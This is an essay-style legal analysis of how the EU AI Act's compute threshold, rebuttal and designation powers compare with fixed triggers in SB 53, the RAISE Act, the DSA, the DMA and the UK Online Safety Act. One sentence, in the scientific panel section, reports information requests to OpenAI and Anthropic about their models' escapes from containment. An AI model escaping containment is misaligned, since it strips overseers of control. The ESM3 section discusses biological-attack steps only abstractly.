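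Under Annex XIII, the Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Digital Markets Act also uses a threshold of 10,000 business users, but it counts only those who were active during the year. A provider that offers a model to 10,000 business customers therefore appears to meet the Annex XIII threshold even if most of them never use it. The presumption settles only one of seven criteria, so the Commission would still have to explain why the model as a whole belongs in the class.

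It is not clear that the Commission could ever designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51(1)(b) covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", but point (a) sets out only capabilities, so there is no impact to compare with. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) states that systemic risks can come from the most advanced models or "from other models that have an equivalent impact". On that reading, the Commission could designate a mediocre model that half of Europe's businesses rely on. The provider could answer that Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which its model lacks. The recital supports the Commission, since it treats significant reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but it cannot override the definition, which is in the Act's operative text.

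The two user criteria also work badly for open models. Anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without registering, so a widely used model may have hardly any registered users. The Commission would need other evidence, such as download counts or the number of products built on the model.

The Commission can amend the annex through delegated acts and could use that power to set the weight of each criterion. However, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission did not plan to make this a priority in 2026.

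### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission can start a designation for equivalence on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the AI Act's scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 independent experts. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). If all 60 seats are filled, an alert needs at least 31 votes.

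Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The second ground is circular for models below the threshold, because one of the conditions in Article 51 is a decision by the Commission, which the alert is supposed to prompt. The wording of the European Commission's *Recital 163* is better because it refers to the criteria that "would lead to" classification. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, an alert must identify a contact point at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

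The panel needs only grounds for suspicion to issue an alert, but the Commission needs much more to designate a model. After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers once it has informed the board of member-state representatives that helps oversee the Act, but it does not have to investigate or designate the model. If it does designate the model, it must give the provider its own reasons and cannot rely on the experts' vote alone. Still, an alert gives the Commission a documented case to start from, and a well-argued one would be hard to ignore.

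The Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and Article 90 began to apply on 2 August. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has since contributed questions to the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes from containment. On 23 November its members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on subjects such as cyber risk and biological weapons, and the announcement mentions no alert.

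### Leaving the class after designation

Once six months have passed since the Commission designated a model for equivalence, the provider can request a reassessment. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must take the request into account and "may" then reassess the model, but it doesn't have to. If it keeps the designation after reassessing, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

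Because the reasons must be new, a provider cannot use a reassessment request to make the most natural complaint, that the Commission was wrong in the first place. Suppose the Commission designates a model on 1 February 2027 because it matches the leading models on a set of benchmarks. If the provider thinks the Commission misread those benchmarks, it has about two months under the EU treaty to challenge the designation in the General Court. That deadline will have passed by 1 August, when the provider can first request reassessment, and it can then argue only that something has changed, for instance that the leading models now score much higher.

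A designated provider owes no extra duties until the Commission has made its case, but once the decision is final, the provider has to supply new reasons for changing it. A provider that contests the presumption carries the burden of proof from the start, but its reasons don't have to be new, because it is arguing that the model should never have been in the class.

If the Commission designated a model because it ranked among the leaders, later progress by other models can help its provider contest the designation. Such progress doesn't help if the Commission designated the model for a specific danger, such as help with a pathogen. The provider might argue that other tools now offer the same help and that its own model adds nothing. The Commission should be slow to accept this argument, because otherwise a danger would no longer be regulated as soon as it became common.

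Article 52(5) provides for reassessment only of designations under Article 52(4), so a provider designated for failure to notify has no express right to it. That provider also missed its chance to file arguments with a notification. It can still present its arguments when the Commission hears it before the decision, and can sue afterwards. The DMA is more generous to companies that remain designated for a long time, because it requires the Commission to review every gatekeeper at least once every three years.

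### Whether ESM3 qualifies

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues in detail for using the equivalence power on a real model. It concludes that regulating ESM3 would be desirable and that the Commission could designate it, but that the model escapes meaningful regulation under the current guidelines.

The main obstacle comes before Annex XIII. The Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 fits easily into other software, and it does several things that a biologist would consider distinct:

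- it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence;
- it finds sequences that fold into a given shape;
- it predicts what a protein does; and
- it designs new proteins from partial descriptions.

Even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, is also above the billion that recital 98 treats as a sign of generality.

ESM3 does not meet the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model, because it produces amino acid sequences and three-dimensional coordinates instead of language, images or video. The Commission's guidelines also exclude a model of "physical systems" from the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

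On the present wording, ESM3 is probably not a general-purpose model. The best textual argument for including it is that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which would be strange if no model that handles them could be general-purpose. But a chatbot that also reads and writes DNA would fit the annex too, so the mention does not show that a protein-only model can qualify. The Commission could try to treat ESM3 as one of the rare exceptions to its criterion, but it would have to prove the model's generality against its own published guidance, and a court could easily find that protein tasks are too alike to make a model general.

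If it were, the seven criteria would give a mixed result:

| Criterion | ESM3 | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 98 billion in the largest version, 1.4 billion in the open one | Weak |
| (b) Data | 771 billion unique tokens, small for a language model but highly specialised | Moderate |
| (c) Compute | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version | Weak against the EU threshold, strong among biology models |
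| (d) Inputs and outputs | Protein sequence, structure and function | Strong |
| (e) Capabilities | Beat an earlier specialised model, ESMFold, at predicting structures, but has little autonomy | Strong in biology, weak elsewhere |
| (f) Business users | No figure published in the paper | Unknown |
| (g) End-users | No figure published in the paper, and the open version can be copied freely | Unknown |

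The case for designating ESM3 depends largely on which models the Commission compares it with. ESM3 is modest next to leading chatbots and cannot hold a conversation, but it was a leader among biology models. Its developers believed at its release that nobody had trained a biology model with more compute, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. Criterion (d) refers to the state of the art "for each modality", which favours comparing ESM3 with other biology models. But ESM3 dates from 2024, so the Commission would have to show how it compares with current models.

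To show that the capabilities matter, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. According to the paper, ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Small improvements at several steps can add up. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance at each of seven independent steps, the whole attempt would succeed about 0.8 per cent of the time. Raising the chance to 60 per cent at four of the steps would double that to about 1.6 per cent.

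These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for ESM3. The paper acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and untested, and that its seven steps leave out much of the difficulty of obtaining materials and a laboratory. It also cites researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to the real-world risk. This is enough to raise the question in an academic argument, but a Commission decision would need laboratory evidence, or at least a careful evaluation of the model by experts in the field.

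The best objection is that the argument combines the properties of two different models. It relies on the open version of ESM3, because anyone can download and run it, and attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute to it. But Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available to outsiders only through a service that filters for safety. The open version has a seventieth of the parameters. If it was trained on the same amount of data, its training took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below even the softer criterion of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

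The developers also deliberately weakened the open version by removing data on viruses from its training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to EvolutionaryScale's *esm3-sm-open-v1*. This makes the open version much less capable than the largest version, which is harder to misuse. A user might restore some of the missing capability by training the open version on public virus data, but the Commission would have to show how much. The objection is weaker for the largest version, because its filters would not count in the classification.

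Even a successful designation would achieve little at first. ESM3 came out in June 2024, so its provider, like Meta with Llama 3.1, would apparently have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody can withdraw the copies of the open version that people have already downloaded. The duties would matter more for the largest version and for successors.

*The Case for ESM3* proposes four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate the model now, or revise its guidelines to include models that do many tasks within one field. The legislature could amend Article 51 so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to enter the class, or regulate biological models through export controls and biosecurity law. The paper recommends immediate designation together with new guidelines. Changing the guidelines first would be safer, because the Commission would then apply a published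 criterion instead of departing from one. Of the three remedies under the AI Act, only amending Article 51 would remove the doubt about generality, but it would take longer.

### How the Commission has used designation

The Commission has used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act. Article 3(8) of that law lets it designate a service that misses the numerical thresholds but meets the three underlying requirements, after a market investigation that should take about twelve months.

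The Commission used this power on iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets. It opened an investigation in September 2023 and designated Apple for iPadOS in April 2024. iPadOS had eleven times as many business users as the threshold required but slightly too few end users, though the Commission expected that number to rise. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in, because Apple's other products discouraged people from switching to a different tablet and the large number of well-paying customers kept app developers on iPadOS. Apple then had six months to comply.

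In November 2025 the Commission opened two further investigations, into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, and aimed to finish them within twelve months. Both companies were already gatekeepers for other services, but their cloud businesses did not meet the thresholds. The thresholds fit cloud services badly because they count users. A cloud provider may have fewer direct customers than a social network, but those customers may run services that hundreds of millions of people depend on.

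iPadOS resembles a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that performs like the leaders. It was close to the numbers, and the Commission could point to further evidence in the same direction. The cloud services are more like ESM3, because the number measures something that matters less for them, and the Commission has to build its case from other facts. That is harder to do under the AI Act, which provides no market investigation and no timetable for designation. Eight months, the time that iPadOS took, is also long in AI. At the current rate of growth, the compute in the largest training runs would rise about two and a half times while the Commission was deciding.

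As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any AI model under the AI Act on either ground, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports designations under a different law. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine", a status that depends on how many people in the EU use the service, regardless of the capabilities of the models behind it.

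## Other designs: fixed triggers and exemptions that companies assess themselves

The AI Act lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, and it lets the Commission add models that the compute threshold misses. Many laws with a numerical threshold allow neither. A company that such a law covers by mistake can dispute the measurement, challenge the rule in court or change its product, but it cannot ask the regulator to treat it as an exception. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses instead let a company decide for itself that it is exempt.

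### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on advanced AI models, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or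 does over a billion dollars of damage. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

The revenue test can change a company's duties while its model stays the same. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and has revenue of $300 million that year and $2 billion in 2027. It has the lighter duties throughout 2027 and the heavier ones from 1 January 2028. If a large technology company controlled the start-up, the parent's revenue would count too, and the heavier duties would apply from the beginning.

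SB 53 has no procedure for a developer to show that its model is harmless or far behind the leading models. The developer can still dispute the facts if the attorney general, the only official who can seek a penalty, sues. It might argue that it used fewer than 10^26 operations, that its revenue was below the threshold, or that its model is not a foundation model because it only forecasts the weather. The attorney general would presumably have to prove otherwise. If the attorney general does so, the duties apply regardless of the model's actual capabilities.

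Even a simple count of operations can be disputed. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but it doesn't mention operations used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts if the data is not publicly accessible. If a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 10^25 to generate non-public data for it, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 by the Commission's method. In California, the developer could argue that the model was still below the 10^26 threshold.

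Over-inclusion does limited harm under SB 53, because the duties are mostly to write and publish documents. A large developer with a weak model still has to assess catastrophic risk and summarise the results, but the summary can be short. California needs a rebuttal procedure less than the EU does, because the AI Act itself requires providers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks.

Under-inclusion is the bigger problem. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took roughly a tenth of the computing power set by California's threshold, and no state agency could bring the model under the law, however capable it was. The law also appears not to cover a company that uses a little extra training to remove the refusals from someone else's open frontier model. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

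The legislature expected this problem. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Until then, the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

Only the legislature can change the numerical thresholds. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still identify models and developers at the frontier. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria favour another numerical threshold over a capability test, because a model's capabilities can't be tested before it is trained.

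The procedure may also be slow, because the legislature would have to pass a bill after receiving a recommendation. If that took a year, the largest training runs would grow about fourfold in the meantime.

New York has copied most of this design. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York and uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

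The amendment introduced the revenue test. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the earlier version identified large developers by compute. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A revenue test protects small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. An AI laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing has only the lighter duties, even if its model is the best in the world.

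New York has given an agency more power than California has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. An agency's rules cannot normally override a definition in a statute, so the office could probably clarify how to count operations but not move the threshold. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act appears to contain no procedure for rebutting coverage and no power to designate a model below the threshold.

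Neither state's law has led to a public dispute about whether a model is covered, but the EU's rules for very large online platforms have led to several over whether a platform is covered.

### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits, publish a database of the advertisements they show, and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

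These duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. The Commission must designate any service with enough users and cannot designate one with too few, and it does not weigh the service's importance or danger as it would under the AI Act. The company has no presumption to rebut, and the service loses its designation only after its user numbers have stayed below the threshold for a full year. The Commission can adjust the 45 million figure, but only to keep it at a tenth of the EU's population.

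Zalando, a German online fashion shop, tried to avoid designation by disputing how many of its users counted. It reported 83 million monthly users, but many of the products on its site are its own stock, and the DSA treats a shop as a platform only where it displays information from other sellers. Zalando used outside sellers' share of the value of sales to estimate that they accounted for about 30 million of its users, well below the threshold.

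The General Court rejected the method in September 2025. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the DSA counts everyone who sees an outside seller's information, whether or not they buy anything. Zalando's method attributed about 36 per cent of users to outside sellers. As a rough calculation, if those sellers also had 36 per cent of product pages and each visitor looked at two pages at random, 59 per cent of visitors would see at least one of the sellers' pages. That would be 49 million people, which is already above the threshold. If each visitor looked at five pages, it would be 74 million.

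Zalando could not say how many of its visitors had seen outside sellers' products. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando and outside sellers sometimes offered the same item on one page, and shoppers learned who was selling it only after choosing a size. The General Court therefore allowed the Commission to treat all 83 million visitors as exposed to outside sellers' products.

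This reasoning brings a rebuttable presumption back into a law that was meant to do without one. Zalando could have had users excluded from the count, but it lost because it had not found a reliable way to identify them. In effect, the Commission could presume that every visitor counted unless the company proved otherwise. But the company could contest only a fact about its users, so evidence that a fashion shop poses little danger to society would not have helped.

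Zalando also complained that the EU had never specified how to count users. The DSA allows the Commission to set a method in a delegated act, but the Commission had not adopted one. The court held that the rule was still clear enough. Each company must choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. A&L Goodbody points out that companies therefore count differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Zalando told the German technology site heise online that this leads to an "incoherent, inconsistent application of the law". It appealed to the Court of Justice in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

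A week after the Zalando judgment, the same court ruled against the Commission over its method for counting users. Large platforms pay the Commission a supervision fee that depends partly on their user numbers. For the 2023 fee, the Commission used a common method based on data from outside firms and attached it to its individual decisions. Meta and TikTok sued, and the General Court annulled the decisions because a method this important belonged in a delegated act. It kept their effects in place temporarily because it found no error in the companies' duty to pay. The Commission has appealed. A company may therefore choose its own method when it reports its users, but the Commission must adopt a delegated act before it imposes one to calculate a fee.

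Amazon had reported more than 45 million users for its shop and accepted that it met the conditions for designation. But it argued that the threshold was unlawful because it interfered with rights such as the freedom to conduct a business. One of its arguments was that the legislature should have used a presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act, which would have let a shop show that it did not pose the risks the law was aimed at.

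The General Court rejected this in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (November 2025). When drafting the DSA, the Commission had considered criteria that would require case-by-case assessment, but decided they would create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon did not deny the extra time and expense. The court concluded that Amazon's alternatives would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needed for supervision.

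The judgment allows the EU to use a fixed trigger, but the court did not decide whether a fixed trigger is better. It asked only whether the legislature's choice was "manifestly inappropriate", and held that a less restrictive option would not by itself make that choice unlawful. The court's point about delay would be a weak argument against the AI Act's presumption, because a company's duties continue while it contests the presumption.

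Amazon also argued that the threshold was in the wrong place, because dangerous and counterfeit goods are more common on small marketplaces, which have less of a reputation to protect. The court replied that a large marketplace can expose far more people to illegal products, and that a company's checks may fail in future even if they worked in the past. The Commission takes a similar view of AI models when it refuses to consider a provider's safeguards. Amazon has appealed, and the Commission has appealed against part of the judgment.

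If Amazon's main argument had succeeded, the finding that the threshold was unlawful for marketplaces would have called the designation of every other large marketplace into question, whereas a successful rebuttal frees only one service.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the DSA. Their user numbers left little room for dispute. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 159 million monthly users for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and about 48 million for Roblox. The companies supplied all of these figures themselves, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The designations brought the total to 28 services, and the three new ones have until January 2027 to comply, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join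 the DSA big leagues* (2026) by the law firm Slaughter and May.

It was harder to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. The threshold applies only to platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that writes its own answers is not obviously a platform or a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this, but it often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million figure covers only users of the search function, who are a fraction of ChatGPT's users in the EU. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from chat.

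It is therefore uncertain how far the duties extend, and counting users doesn't settle the question. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one of them. If so, OpenAI has to consider, for example, how ordinary conversations affect users' mental health. Otherwise, the assessment may largely exclude the most widely used part of the product.

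The designation also shows that a fixed trigger does not always work quickly. OpenAI reported about 120 million users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold, but the Commission took another ten months to designate it. By contrast, Amazon published its user numbers on 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated its shop just over nine weeks later, on 25 April. TikTok's designation under the Digital Markets Act took about as long as Amazon's, even though the Commission had to answer ByteDance's objections. The fixed trigger saves time mainly by ruling out market investigations, which took about five months for the companies that obtained one.

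### Wikipedia and the UK's categories

The UK's Online Safety Act also puts the heaviest duties on the largest services, but lets a government minister set the thresholds. Under regulations made in 2025, a service is in Category 1 if it recommends content to users by algorithm and has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK. The threshold falls to 7 million if the service also lets users forward or share what others have posted. Ofcom, the communications regulator, decides which services meet these conditions and puts them on a register. A service on the register cannot avoid the duties by showing that it is safe.

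The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, feared that the regulations would cover the site along with the social networks they were aimed at. Category 1 services must let adult users verify their identity and filter out people who have not verified theirs. Wikipedia depends on volunteers who often edit anonymously, some of them at risk from governments or people they write about. Wikimedia said that to stay out of Category 1 it would have to cut its UK audience by about three quarters or switch off important features.

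Wikimedia and one of its volunteer editors asked the High Court in London to review the regulations. They argued that the minister had failed to consider what the Act required and had chosen irrationally broad criteria. In August 2025, Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the claim. He found that the minister had followed Ofcom's advice on which combinations of size and features spread content quickly and widely, and was entitled to use general criteria even if they caught some services that did not resemble social networks. He also refused to let the human rights arguments proceed, largely because Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1.

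The judge left open further legal challenges by Wikimedia. If Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1, Wikimedia could challenge that decision, for example by arguing that Wikipedia's tools are not a recommender system under the regulations. If the decision was correct but Wikipedia could not operate under the Category 1 duties, the minister might have to amend the regulations or create an exemption, and refusing to do so could be unlawful. The judge stressed that his ruling did not give Ofcom and the minister a "green light" to impose rules that would seriously hamper Wikipedia.

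Under a rebuttable presumption, Wikimedia could have accepted the thresholds, explained why an encyclopedia written by volunteers is different, and asked the regulator for an exemption. Without that option, it had to challenge regulations that apply to every large service in the country before it knew whether they applied to Wikipedia.

Fixed triggers therefore shift litigation to how the regulator measures a company (Zalando), whether the rule is valid (Amazon), and how the government wrote it (Wikimedia). Peers also lists challenges to designation by Pornhub, XNXX, XVideos and Stripchat. Zalando waited two years and four months after its designation for a judgment, and Amazon waited almost two years and seven months. These waits were close to the two years and nine months that Meta waited under the Digital Markets Act.

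But the regulator has usually won. In the cases decided so far, the courts have upheld each threshold and each application of it, except on the fees, which the companies still had to pay. A fixed trigger gives a company fewer good arguments, so the Commission can defend it more easily even if companies sue just as often. The disadvantage is that companies like Wikimedia may have a strong case for an exception but no procedure for making it.

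A compute threshold that companies couldn't rebut would probably lead to similar disputes. Companies would argue about whether to count synthetic data or discarded training runs, whether a specialised model is a foundation model, and whether a legislature could reasonably choose 10^26. A detailed counting method in the law would leave less to argue about, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

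### High-risk systems that providers exempt themselves

The AI Act takes a very different approach to AI systems for sensitive purposes. An AI system here is a product that people use, such as a program for sorting job applications, rather than the general-purpose model it may run on. Annex III lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and border control. Providers of such systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and arrange for human oversight.

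A list of uses is over-inclusive in the same way as a number. A program that ranks job applicants can ruin someone's prospects, while one that converts their CVs to a standard format probably cannot, but employers use both in recruitment. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies if the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

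- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications;
- improve the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the language of a finished text;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, such as checking whether a teacher has graded inconsistently; or
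- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing the files.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether meeting one of these conditions is enough. A provider could argue that a system is automatically exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task. A regulator could answer that the system must also pose no significant risk, because that is the general rule and the conditions only limit when a provider may rely on it. The difference would matter for a program that only sorts asylum applications into categories but often misclassifies urgent ones.

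The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. That definition covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. A program that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application afterwards. Profiling is a conclusive trigger inside the exemption, and it excludes many of the systems that providers would most like to exempt.

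The provider decides whether its system qualifies, without getting permission first. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service, to register the system in an EU database, and to give the documentation to national authorities on request.

The provider also controls much of the evidence. All four conditions depend on what the system is "intended" to do, and the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company could describe a program as preparing files for a caseworker, even if busy caseworkers accept whatever it suggests. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot change how much compute it used in training by describing the model differently.

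The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left this arrangement largely intact. The European Commission had proposed abolishing the duty to register exempt systems, which would have made them almost invisible to regulators and the public, but the Parliament and the Council kept it. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no track record yet to show how honestly providers assess themselves.

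Another amendment affects which systems are on the list. Annex III covers AI that serves as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. Under the version in Osborne Clarke's text, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A program that only saves a water company energy would not have that purpose. But the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so the program would be covered if a fault could contaminate the supply.

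Authorities can overrule a provider under Article 80. If a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk after all, it must evaluate the system. If the evaluation confirms this, the authority orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and can set a deadline. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office most of this supervision for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

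A provider can be fined if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The consequences of an honest mistake are much lighter, because the provider gets time to correct it. A provider in doubt therefore has good reason to claim the exemption, which frees it from the duties at once and which an authority may never check. A developer that wrongly decides its general-purpose model is exempt from the compute rules takes a greater risk, because its duties apply from the day the model qualified.

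Self-assessment suits high-risk systems better than it would suit the most advanced models. Thousands of companies may sell software for the uses in Annex III, and no regulator could approve each exemption in advance. Far fewer models are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a mistake about one of them could do much more harm.

### The designs compared

The table sets these laws beside the AI Act's compute threshold and the EU's rules for gatekeepers.

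| Law | Who decides | Who bears the burden | Do duties apply in the meantime? | Can cases below the line be added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer applies the definition, and a court decides if the state sues | Presumably the state, on the facts | Yes, if the definition fits | Only by changing the law |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission, from the company's user count | The Commission, but the company must show which users to leave out | No, they start four months after designation | No |
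| UK Online Safety Act, Category 1 | Ofcom, under the minister's regulations | Ofcom, on whether the service meets the conditions | No, not before registration | Only by changing the regulations |
| Digital Markets Act | The Commission | The company above the numbers, the Commission below them | No, they start six months after designation | Yes, after a market investigation |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | The provider above the threshold, the Commission below it | Yes above the threshold, no below it until designation | Yes, by designating the model |
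| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | The provider, unless an authority overrules it | The provider must document its reasons, and the authority must justify overruling them | No, if the provider claims the exemption | Only by adding a use to the list, not a single system |

A lawsuit does not normally suspend a company's duties under any of the EU laws. Amazon briefly won an order that let it delay making its database of advertisements public while its case was pending, but the Court of Justice overturned the order.

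The designs also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to comply anyway, as does a developer in California with a model above 10^26. A platform with 100 million users has none of the DSA's extra duties until the Commission designates it, which is why ChatGPT could avoid them for months after OpenAI reported enough users to qualify. If a provider wrongly exempts its recruitment program, the program stays exempt until an authority notices.

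## Whether presumptions reduce arbitrariness, and at what cost

The main argument for making a threshold rebuttable concerns fairness to companies near it. It has three premises:

1. A sharp line treats nearly identical models differently.
2. Under a fixed trigger, crossing the line settles whether the duties apply. Under a presumption, it settles only who has to prove what.
3. Less therefore depends on which side of the line a model falls.

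The first premise is plainly true. The other two hold only under conditions that the AI Act meets in part.

### How many models are near the line

No test of capability could distinguish a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP from one trained with 1.01 × 10^25. This matters because many models come close to the threshold. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of them, and nine of those 25 were below 2 × 10^25. It lists another 22 models that are probably under the threshold but might be over it.

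The US company Inflection AI said its language model Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless put the model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because it outperforms its predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25 FLOP. If the lower figure is right, the threshold awkwardly leaves the better model unregulated even though its weaker predecessor is right at the threshold.

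People call a compute threshold arbitrary for two reasons. The stronger objection is that a trivial difference in compute has a large legal consequence. A presumption can make that consequence smaller. The other objection is that nobody can say why the threshold is 10^25 FLOP rather than 1.2 × 10^25. A presumption doesn't fix this, but the objection is weak because some number is necessary, and a voting age of 18 has the same defect.

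### What still depends on the line

Under the AI Act, crossing the threshold shifts the burden of proof to the provider and requires it to notify the Commission. The provider also owes the full duties unless and until its arguments succeed. If it never contests the presumption, the effect is the same as that of a fixed trigger.

Even if every provider contested the presumption, the line would still decide the doubtful cases. Let *p* again be the probability, on all the evidence, that a model has high-impact capabilities, and let *s* be the standard of proof, which for simplicity is the same for providers and the Commission. A model above the line leaves the class if *p* is at most 1 − *s*. A model below the line enters it, by designation, if *p* is at least *s*. Between those values, two models with identical evidence are treated differently if their compute puts them on opposite sides of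 the line.

Imagine many pairs of models, one just above the line and one just below, in which both members of a pair have the same *p*. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the law treats this share of the pairs differently:

| Standard of proof | Fixed trigger | Presumption alone | Presumption with designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
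| 90% | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The even spread is a made-up assumption, but the pattern does not depend on it. The stricter the standard for rebuttal, the more the outcome depends on the threshold alone. If EU courts apply the "high degree of plausibility" test from the gatekeeper cases, the presumption will make the line only a little less arbitrary. Designating companies below the line also reduces arbitrariness as much as rebuttal does, although the usual argument mentions only the company caught above it.

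The table understates the share of pairs treated differently, because it assumes that every provider with a winning case contests the presumption and that the Commission designates every model it could. If the standard is 75 per cent, but only half of the providers who could win contest and the Commission designates only one in ten of the models it could, the share rises from 50 to 85 per cent.

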